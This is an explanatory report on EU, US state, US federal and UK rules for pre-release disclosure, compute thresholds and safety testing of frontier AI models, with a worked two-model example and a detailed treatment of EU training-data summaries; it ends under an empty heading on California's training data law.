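# Pre-release disclosure and safety testing rules for frontier AI in the EU, the US and the UK

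## What the rules ask of developers and where they came from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions about virology and carry out long jobs on a computer. The few companies that train and release such models, called developers here and "providers" in EU law, release them in many countries at once. Governments worry that someone will use a model to build a weapon or attack a computer network, or that a model will do serious damage outside its developer's control. The developer usually knows the most about how likely either is, so since 2023 governments have required or asked developers to share what they know and, in some cases, to let outsiders check it.

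The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, regulate pre-release disclosure and safety testing by law. The US federal government relies on agreements with the companies. The United Kingdom has a government testing body, but no statute requires developers to deal with it.

### From training to release

A model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer starts with random weights, and over weeks or months thousands of chips adjust them so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous collection of text, code and images. The developer then trains the model further by giving it examples of good answers to imitate (fine-tuning) and rewarding it for getting tasks right (reinforcement learning).

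Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation. Lawmakers use it to decide which models to cover because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. It is a crude measure, since two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in ability. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the state's law, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the total.

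An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A tester might check whether the model can break into a simulated company network, have biologists judge whether its answers would help a novice grow a pathogen, or spend a week trying to persuade it to answer requests it normally refuses. Some tests need a special version of the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give US government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that the testers can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

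A developer needs a rule for acting on the results, and a safety framework provides it. The framework is a written policy that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for, at what level it acts and what it then does.

A company's own staff often use a model before outsiders can, for instance to write code or run research. This is called internal use, and a company can keep a model in internal use permanently. A model is released when outsiders can use it. California's term is "deploy", which covers letting anyone outside the company use the model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving the model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give a testing body several weeks with a model without triggering the duties that apply on release.

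A government can step in at any of these stages. Before training, it can ask what the developer plans to build, and during training, how well the developer protects the weights from theft. Once there are test results, it can ask to see them, or ask for the model and run its own tests. At release, it can require the developer to publish a document, and afterwards to report what went wrong. Internal use is harder to oversee because outsiders can't observe it. California requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

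### The instruments in December 2026

- The EU's AI Act is Regulation 2024/1689, which the European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Its heaviest duties on models apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short), whose developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
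- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, of July 2025, is a voluntary way for a developer to show that it complies with those duties.
- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state; large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.
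- New York's RAISE Act follows California's text closely, often word for word. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement there. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and according to Davis Polk, another law firm, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
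- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, dates from 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out what it adds to the other two: large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.
- The US federal government tests models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, under voluntary agreements. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) names five participants: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a second voluntary scheme, for models with advanced cyber capabilities.
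- The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before release because the companies let it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended that arrangement in August 2026 but did not rule out a law, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported.

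### Duty, code and request

For anyone who has to comply, it matters a great deal which of these instruments a developer can decline.

| | Legal duty | Voluntary code that helps prove compliance | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Code of Practice | |
| US states | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | | A few clauses inside the statutes |
| US federal government | | | CAISI agreements; the June 2026 scheme |
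| UK | | | AISI testing |

A developer that ignores a legal duty breaks the law, and a public authority can seek a penalty. Signing the Code of Practice, by contrast, is voluntary. The AI Act still binds developers that don't sign, and they have to show compliance in some other way, which is less predictable.

Neither the UK nor the US legally requires companies to accept a request from AISI or CAISI, and the June 2026 order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Companies have other reasons to agree. AISI offers technical help with their safety decisions, and CAISI describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Critics think relying on goodwill is not enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator with the power to compel access, according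 to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Statutes also contain requests, which can be mistaken for duties. Under SB 53, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold and to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

### Where the rules came from

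The EU's Act dates back furthest, to April 2021, when the Commission proposed it as a law about uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers. Negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models later, as chatbots spread. Most of what the American states and the two testing bodies do today originated between October 2023 and September 2025.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 of the order, in the White House text, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or that showed an intent to. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defence. Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

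- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it. Until official testing guidance existed, this covered any tests the company had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

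Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. All three state laws use the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model, and the law firm McDermott traces the Illinois figure directly to the order in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The states did not adopt the lower threshold for biological models, and none of them requires developers to publish planned training runs.

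Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit established the practice of governments testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day, lists the EU, the US, the UK and eight other countries alongside companies that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government (2023) reported in its summary of the summit that several countries and the developers had agreed on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Britain contributed the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Ministers told the UK Parliament that companies at the summit had committed to work with the institute so that it could test their models before deployment.

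Nobody wrote that commitment into law, so AISI still relies on developers' consent. US testing has a similar history. CAISI's testing began under Biden, in a body modelled on foreign safety institutes (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It continued after the executive order ended because it had never depended on the reporting duty.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, made safety frameworks a general expectation. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government announced that those without a published framework would produce one before the following summit, in France in early 2025. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the evaluation group METR, compares their policies. According to the law firm Freshfields, the commitments also required each company to set thresholds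 at which it considered a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

California and New York both wrote the framework into law. Both legislatures said that the major developers already published such documents voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough, or consistently enough. Neither state adopted the Seoul promise to stop. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds and how it weighs test results when it decides on release, but the statutes do not set a level of risk that rules out a release. However, both laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a company that includes its Seoul promise in that document makes the promise legally binding on itself.

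California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost and so could give the public false comfort about smaller models that might prove just as dangerous.

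After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group. SB 53 grew out of the group's final report, published in June 2025. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the new bill much narrower than its predecessor and very light-touch, and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 still selects models by training compute, despite the earlier objection about size.

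*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes the case for the lighter design. It argues that policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed, so a law that mainly produces evidence is a sensible first step. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone checking what the companies disclose, and SB 53 dropped the compulsory audits that would have done some of that checking. Illinois revived the requirement in 2026.

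### Model A and Model B

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion plans to release two models in the EU, the US and the UK on 1 March 2027. Model A is the most capable model the developer has built. Model B is smaller and took less compute to train.

The company's revenue is far above 500 million dollars, the threshold at which the state laws treat a frontier developer as large, so it can expect the fuller set of duties. On the release date, California's law will have been in force for fourteen months, and New York's and most of Illinois's for two. The Illinois provisions on safety frameworks and audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

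Before March, the company also has to decide whether to sign the Code of Practice and whether to give CAISI and AISI early access, which would mean having Model A ready for testers some weeks before the launch. If its engineers are already using Model A in their own work, any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use belongs in the summaries the company must already send California. Model B may prove more difficult than Model A, because a model can fall below the threshold in one jurisdiction and above it in another.

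## Working out which models and developers are covered

To work out whether most of these laws apply, a developer needs to know its model's training compute. The EU and the three US states all set their main thresholds in FLOP, though at different levels, and the states also test the company's revenue. The UK has no legal test for which models or developers are covered.

### Estimating the compute

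Engineers usually start from a simple formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

Model A has 10^12 parameters and trains on 3.3 × 10^13 tokens, so its training compute is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Model B has 2 × 10^11 parameters and trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

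The formula can mislead because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token (a design called a mixture of experts), and only the parameters in use count. If Model A used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would drop to 2 × 10^25, although its advertised size would stay the same.

The formula also leaves out later training, which both the state laws and the EU count toward the total. Unlike the state laws, the EU's Act also mentions compute used to generate synthetic training data. Model B would need another 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the states' threshold, more than its whole first run, but a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning should still keep a running total.

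### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore generally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

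Both models are far above the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the 10^25 threshold matters more to their developer. A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. Model A's training compute is twenty times that threshold, and Model B's is nearly five times.

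The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually learn this before the model crosses the threshold. Anyone planning to train Model A can calculate its training compute before the run begins, and the run passes 10^25 when it is about a twentieth complete. The deadline can therefore pass months before release. No US state requires a notice about a particular model that early. Of the rules now in force, this one is the closest to the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order.

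With its notification, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. This argument would be hopeless for Model A, which is the most capable model its developer has built. For Model B, the company could submit test results showing that it is well behind the leading models, and the argument might succeed. But Model B is presumed to present systemic risks unless the Commission accepts the argument, so the company should prepare to meet the full duties on 1 March.

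The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as systemic-risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It weighs the model's size, training data, test results and reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that this leaves the Commission a lot of leeway, because the standard of "the most advanced models" changes as models improve. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

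Selling only to other businesses does not exempt a developer. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the original developer keeps its duties for the model unless it has expressly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

### Modified and open models

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Model A, that is about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which hardly any customer would use.

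Developers often keep their training compute secret, though. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. A customer that didn't know Model A's training compute would therefore become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the limit for a customer that did. It is worth asking the original developer for the figure before making a large modification.

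The state laws have no one-third rule. Compute for a "preceding foundation model" counts toward the total, so a small company that fine-tunes an open copy of Model A ends up with a model above 10^26. The wording does not settle whether that makes the company a frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The better reading is probably that the company must have used that much compute itself, since the other reading would impose a frontier developer's duties on thousands of small firms.

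In the EU, developers of open models can skip the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model if they use a free and open licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. They must also not make money from the model, a condition the Commission interprets broadly. For example, developers lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use under a second licence or collect users' personal data for anything beyond security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that systemic-risk models do not qualify, so publishing the weights of Model A or Model B would not exempt the company. The three states treat open models the same as closed ones, because letting outsiders copy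 or modify a frontier model counts as deploying it.

### The state tests

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations and for a large developer at more than $500 million in annual revenue. Connecticut uses the same figures in a 2026 law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

A company over only the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report for each release and report critical safety incidents. A company also over the revenue threshold must provide a safety framework, risk assessments in the transparency report and summaries on internal use. An early version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at 100 million dollars. California's legislature raised it to 500 million to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 53 APCP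 analysis*, 2025).

The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's total and includes affiliates' revenue. A laboratory with no sales therefore counts as large if its parent company's revenue is high enough, and a start-up whose revenue grows past the threshold can become large on the following 1 January.

| Test | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | Covered | Covered |
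| EU systemic-risk model | Above 10^25 FLOP, presumed | Covered | Covered, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| State frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| Heavier state duties | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Apply | Do not apply to this model |
| UK | None | No legal duty | No legal duty |

In Britain, where AISI tests only by consent, the developer has nothing to calculate.

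### Does compute still identify the frontier?

There is now good evidence that the states' threshold is too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting that later training does not bring the models under the state laws. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10^26, which is consistent with Kaplan's statement about "most" of the models.

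Under California's law, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer if it has trained a single model using more than 10^26 operations. But the law does not require a transparency report for a Claude model below that threshold, however capable the model is. The EU's threshold does better here because it presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Better algorithms explain much of this. They let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable every year. A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models. As compute gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, and the EU will presume systemic risk in models that are nowhere near the frontier, as it may already do with Model B.

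Lawmakers still have reasons to use compute. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the state's definitions, to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, while a test of the model's abilities does badly on both because nobody can run it until the model exists and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Outsiders may find compute hard to verify, however. Kaplan also reports that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have usually been too high, so an outsider relying on them could easily conclude that Anthropic owed California a report when it did not.

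One alternative to measuring compute is to test for the dangerous ability itself, as the US government plans to do with a classified benchmark in its June 2026 scheme. Another is to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories each set limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, and Kaplan lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing how laboratories might pace themselves, and neither proposed using loss to decide who a law covers.

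A legislature could also regulate large AI developers and cover every model they make. That would include the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but it would miss a small laboratory with one very capable model.

The EU sets a low compute threshold, but developers can contest a model's classification and regulators can designate models below the threshold. For now, this approach can correct both wrongful inclusions and wrongful exclusions, but it leaves developers less certain about whether their models are covered. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation praises the state's thresholds as clear and narrow, though it too thinks the definition of a frontier model needs work.

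The EU can also revise its thresholds more easily. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, without a new law, and can revise the 10^23 figure in its guidelines at any time. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department stopped taking public comments for it on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures. In Illinois, the state emergency management agency can recommend updates in its annual reports, which start in 2029.

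### Models that stay inside the company

Developers can use a model internally long before they release it. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

The state laws explicitly mention internal use. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it plans to sell the model. If Model A were never released, its developer would still have to cover it in the safety framework and send the states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using it internally. The developer might also have to report a critical safety incident involving the model. It would need a transparency report only if it released the model.

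It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that no one outside the developer can use. The Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. A model used only internally does not easily fit that definition.

Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, sets out the arguments for and against applying the EU AI Act to AI that a developer uses internally. The Act also applies to companies that put an "AI system" into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. A chatbot or coding agent that a developer builds for its own staff in Dublin or Paris seems to qualify. However, this provision covers systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, while the heaviest duties apply to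 models.

Under Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its commercial products would have trouble relying on that exception.

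The best argument against coverage is a different exception, for systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. AI developers use their internal models heavily for research. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers a model used internally unless research is its sole purpose, and that it does not cover testing before internal use begins. On that view, the Act covers a model that also writes product code or helps the legal department. This seems the more natural reading of "sole", but Pistillo calls the question open, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

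The dispute matters only for models that a developer keeps off the EU market. A developer that plans to release a systemic-risk model there must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle, including the months before release. The company therefore can't treat its engineers' early use of Model A as outside the EU rules.

### When each duty starts

| Date | Where | What starts |
|---|---|---|
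| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties on general-purpose and systemic-risk models, including notification |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission's enforcement powers |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | Transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries, disclosure statements, whistleblower rules |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
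| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Safety frameworks and the annual audit duty |

The Illinois Act's provisions on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incidents have no start date of their own, so they take effect with the Act as a whole on 1 January 2027. This supports Wilson Sonsini's reading that only the framework and audit provisions start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that transparency and incident reports also start in 2028, because it lists them in a sentence that opens with that date. A company that first becomes a large developer after the audit rules begin has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it.

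In 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, although Illinois will not yet require a framework. This makes little practical difference for Model A, because California already requires its developer to have one, and the developer can summarise the same assessments in both states.

The EU's August 2027 deadline applies only to models the company was already selling in the EU before August 2025. Any of those models above 10^25 FLOP must meet the full systemic-risk requirements by then. Model A and Model B launch in March 2027 and must comply from the first day.

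## Disclosing how the model was trained

Once a developer knows which laws cover its model, it has to work out what to disclose about the model's training, and to whom. Members of the public may want this information, especially authors and publishers who suspect the developer copied their work. Regulators want it so they can check compliance. Companies that build products on the model need it to understand what they are selling and meet their own legal duties.

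| | The public | The regulator | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | Shorter technical documentation |
| California | Statement on training datasets | Nothing beyond the public statement | Nothing beyond the public statement |
| New York and Illinois | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| US federal government | Nothing | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Nothing |
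| UK | Nothing | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Nothing |

### Technical documentation in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, so it covers both Model A and Model B. The company must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption for open models does not cover the copyright policy or the summary.

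Annex XI to the Act lists what regulators can see, and Annex XII lists what goes to businesses.

| Information | Regulators (Annex XI) | Businesses (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the developer cleaned and filtered it | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, how the developer obtained and selected it, checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Yes | No |
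| Training methods and main design choices, with reasons | Yes | No |
| Training compute and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |
| Maximum input size, and the hardware and software the model works with | No | Yes |

The developer keeps the Annex XI documentation up to date and gives it to the AI Office or a national authority only when asked. For a systemic-risk model, the documentation must also describe the developer's evaluations.

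A developer that has not measured its energy consumption can estimate it from the compute used. Suppose the chips that trained Model A each performed 10^15 useful operations a second and drew 2 kilowatts, including cooling. Model A's 2 × 10^26 operations would then have taken about 56 million chip-hours and 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Annex XII leaves out training compute, so the developer can withhold the figure from a customer that needs it to work out whether a large modification would make the customer a provider. Article 53 also lets the developer protect trade secrets when it informs customers. Regulators do get confidential details but must keep them confidential.

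### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the rights holder has opted out. The AI Act requires each developer to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting those opt-outs.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. If Model A's developer trains it in Texas, it must still respect a French newspaper's opt-out. However, this territorial scope comes from Recital 106, not from an article of the Act, so a developer might contest it in court.

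Websites commonly opt out through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) should not visit. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to following robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable protocols. In December 2025 the Commission was still consulting on those protocols (SCL, *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, 2025). Such opt-outs work poorly for people who don't control the sites where their work appears, such as a photographer who can't edit the robots.txt file of a magazine website that publishes her pictures.

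The Act does not require the developer to publish its copyright policy.

### The public summary, field by field

The public gets much less information than regulators do. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form that every provider must complete and publish by the day the model enters the EU market. The provider must post the completed summary on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If the provider keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

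The form opens with the provider, the model, any earlier model that the provider modified to make it, and the model's EU release date. For each of text, images, audio and video, the provider ticks one of three size ranges. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the latest date on which it collected data.

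The main part of the form covers where the data came from:

- For public datasets, the developer names and links each large one, meaning a dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used in that medium. It describes the rest in general terms.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it discloses only that it has licences and which media they cover.
- For other private datasets, it names those that are already publicly known and describes the others generally.
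- For data it scraped from the web, it names its crawlers and explains their purpose and how they treat paywalls, captchas and robots.txt. It also gives the months of collection, the kinds of site and a list of the most relevant domain names.
- For user data, it discloses whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other products, and describes those products.
- For synthetic data, it names any model on the market whose outputs it trained on, and gives some information about unreleased ones.
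- A last field covers everything else, such as books the developer scanned itself or answers it paid experts to write.

The form ends with the measures the developer took to respect opt-outs and to keep illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the data.

For website owners, the list of domains matters most. The developer must list the top 10% of all domain names by the size of the content it scraped and used. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The scope of this requirement caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The natural reading is that the developer ranks its domains by size and lists the top tenth, so if Model A's data came from 12 million domains, the list would have 1.2 million names. A developer might instead try to list only the largest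 sites that together supplied a tenth of the content, which could be a very short list. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped domains that aren't on the list.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require developers to disclose individual works, the exact mix of sources or the details of how they curate data. As a result, a company that trained overwhelmingly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single dataset, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a blog post comparing published summaries.

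### What developers have published

The duty began in August 2025, but for months the largest developers did not use the template. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own design for the template, criticised major developers for this and quoted the brief description of training data that Google had published with Gemini 3 Pro. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, offered a likely explanation: the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

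In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. They scored all five documents against 242 criteria, some about transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and some about usefulness (whether people could find and understand it).

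Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used a certain type of data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers chose the scoring weights themselves, and one researcher scored each document while another checked the result, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact percentages.

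Many more summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August 2026, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and the lab has graded 64 of them. Small developers of open models get most of the top grades. The lab gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C.

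The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls this analysis preliminary. The figure may overstate the number of breaches because one summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each. Summaries are also hard to find because there is no official register.

In August the lab found that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release in September, doesn't list them either. In the field for domain names, OpenAI described only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, legal and government resources and "region-specific portals". The template calls for a list of names, so this entry looks incomplete.

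Other answers in the same document are more informative. OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, and one large public dataset, Common Crawl, which is a free archive of web pages. It said its scraped data dates from about March 2013 to May 2026. It answered "no" when asked about data from users' interactions with the model, but "yes" when asked about data from its other products, which it said include ChatGPT. Someone who read only the first of these two answers could easily conclude that OpenAI does not train on people's conversations.

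The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright compliance, including the training summary, and that some leading developers received separate requests about safety and security. The Commission did not name the companies. The requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

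The requests may already have had some effect. By early August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's later tally includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. But developers were also releasing new models in those months, and the lab was still searching for older summaries.

### California's training data law

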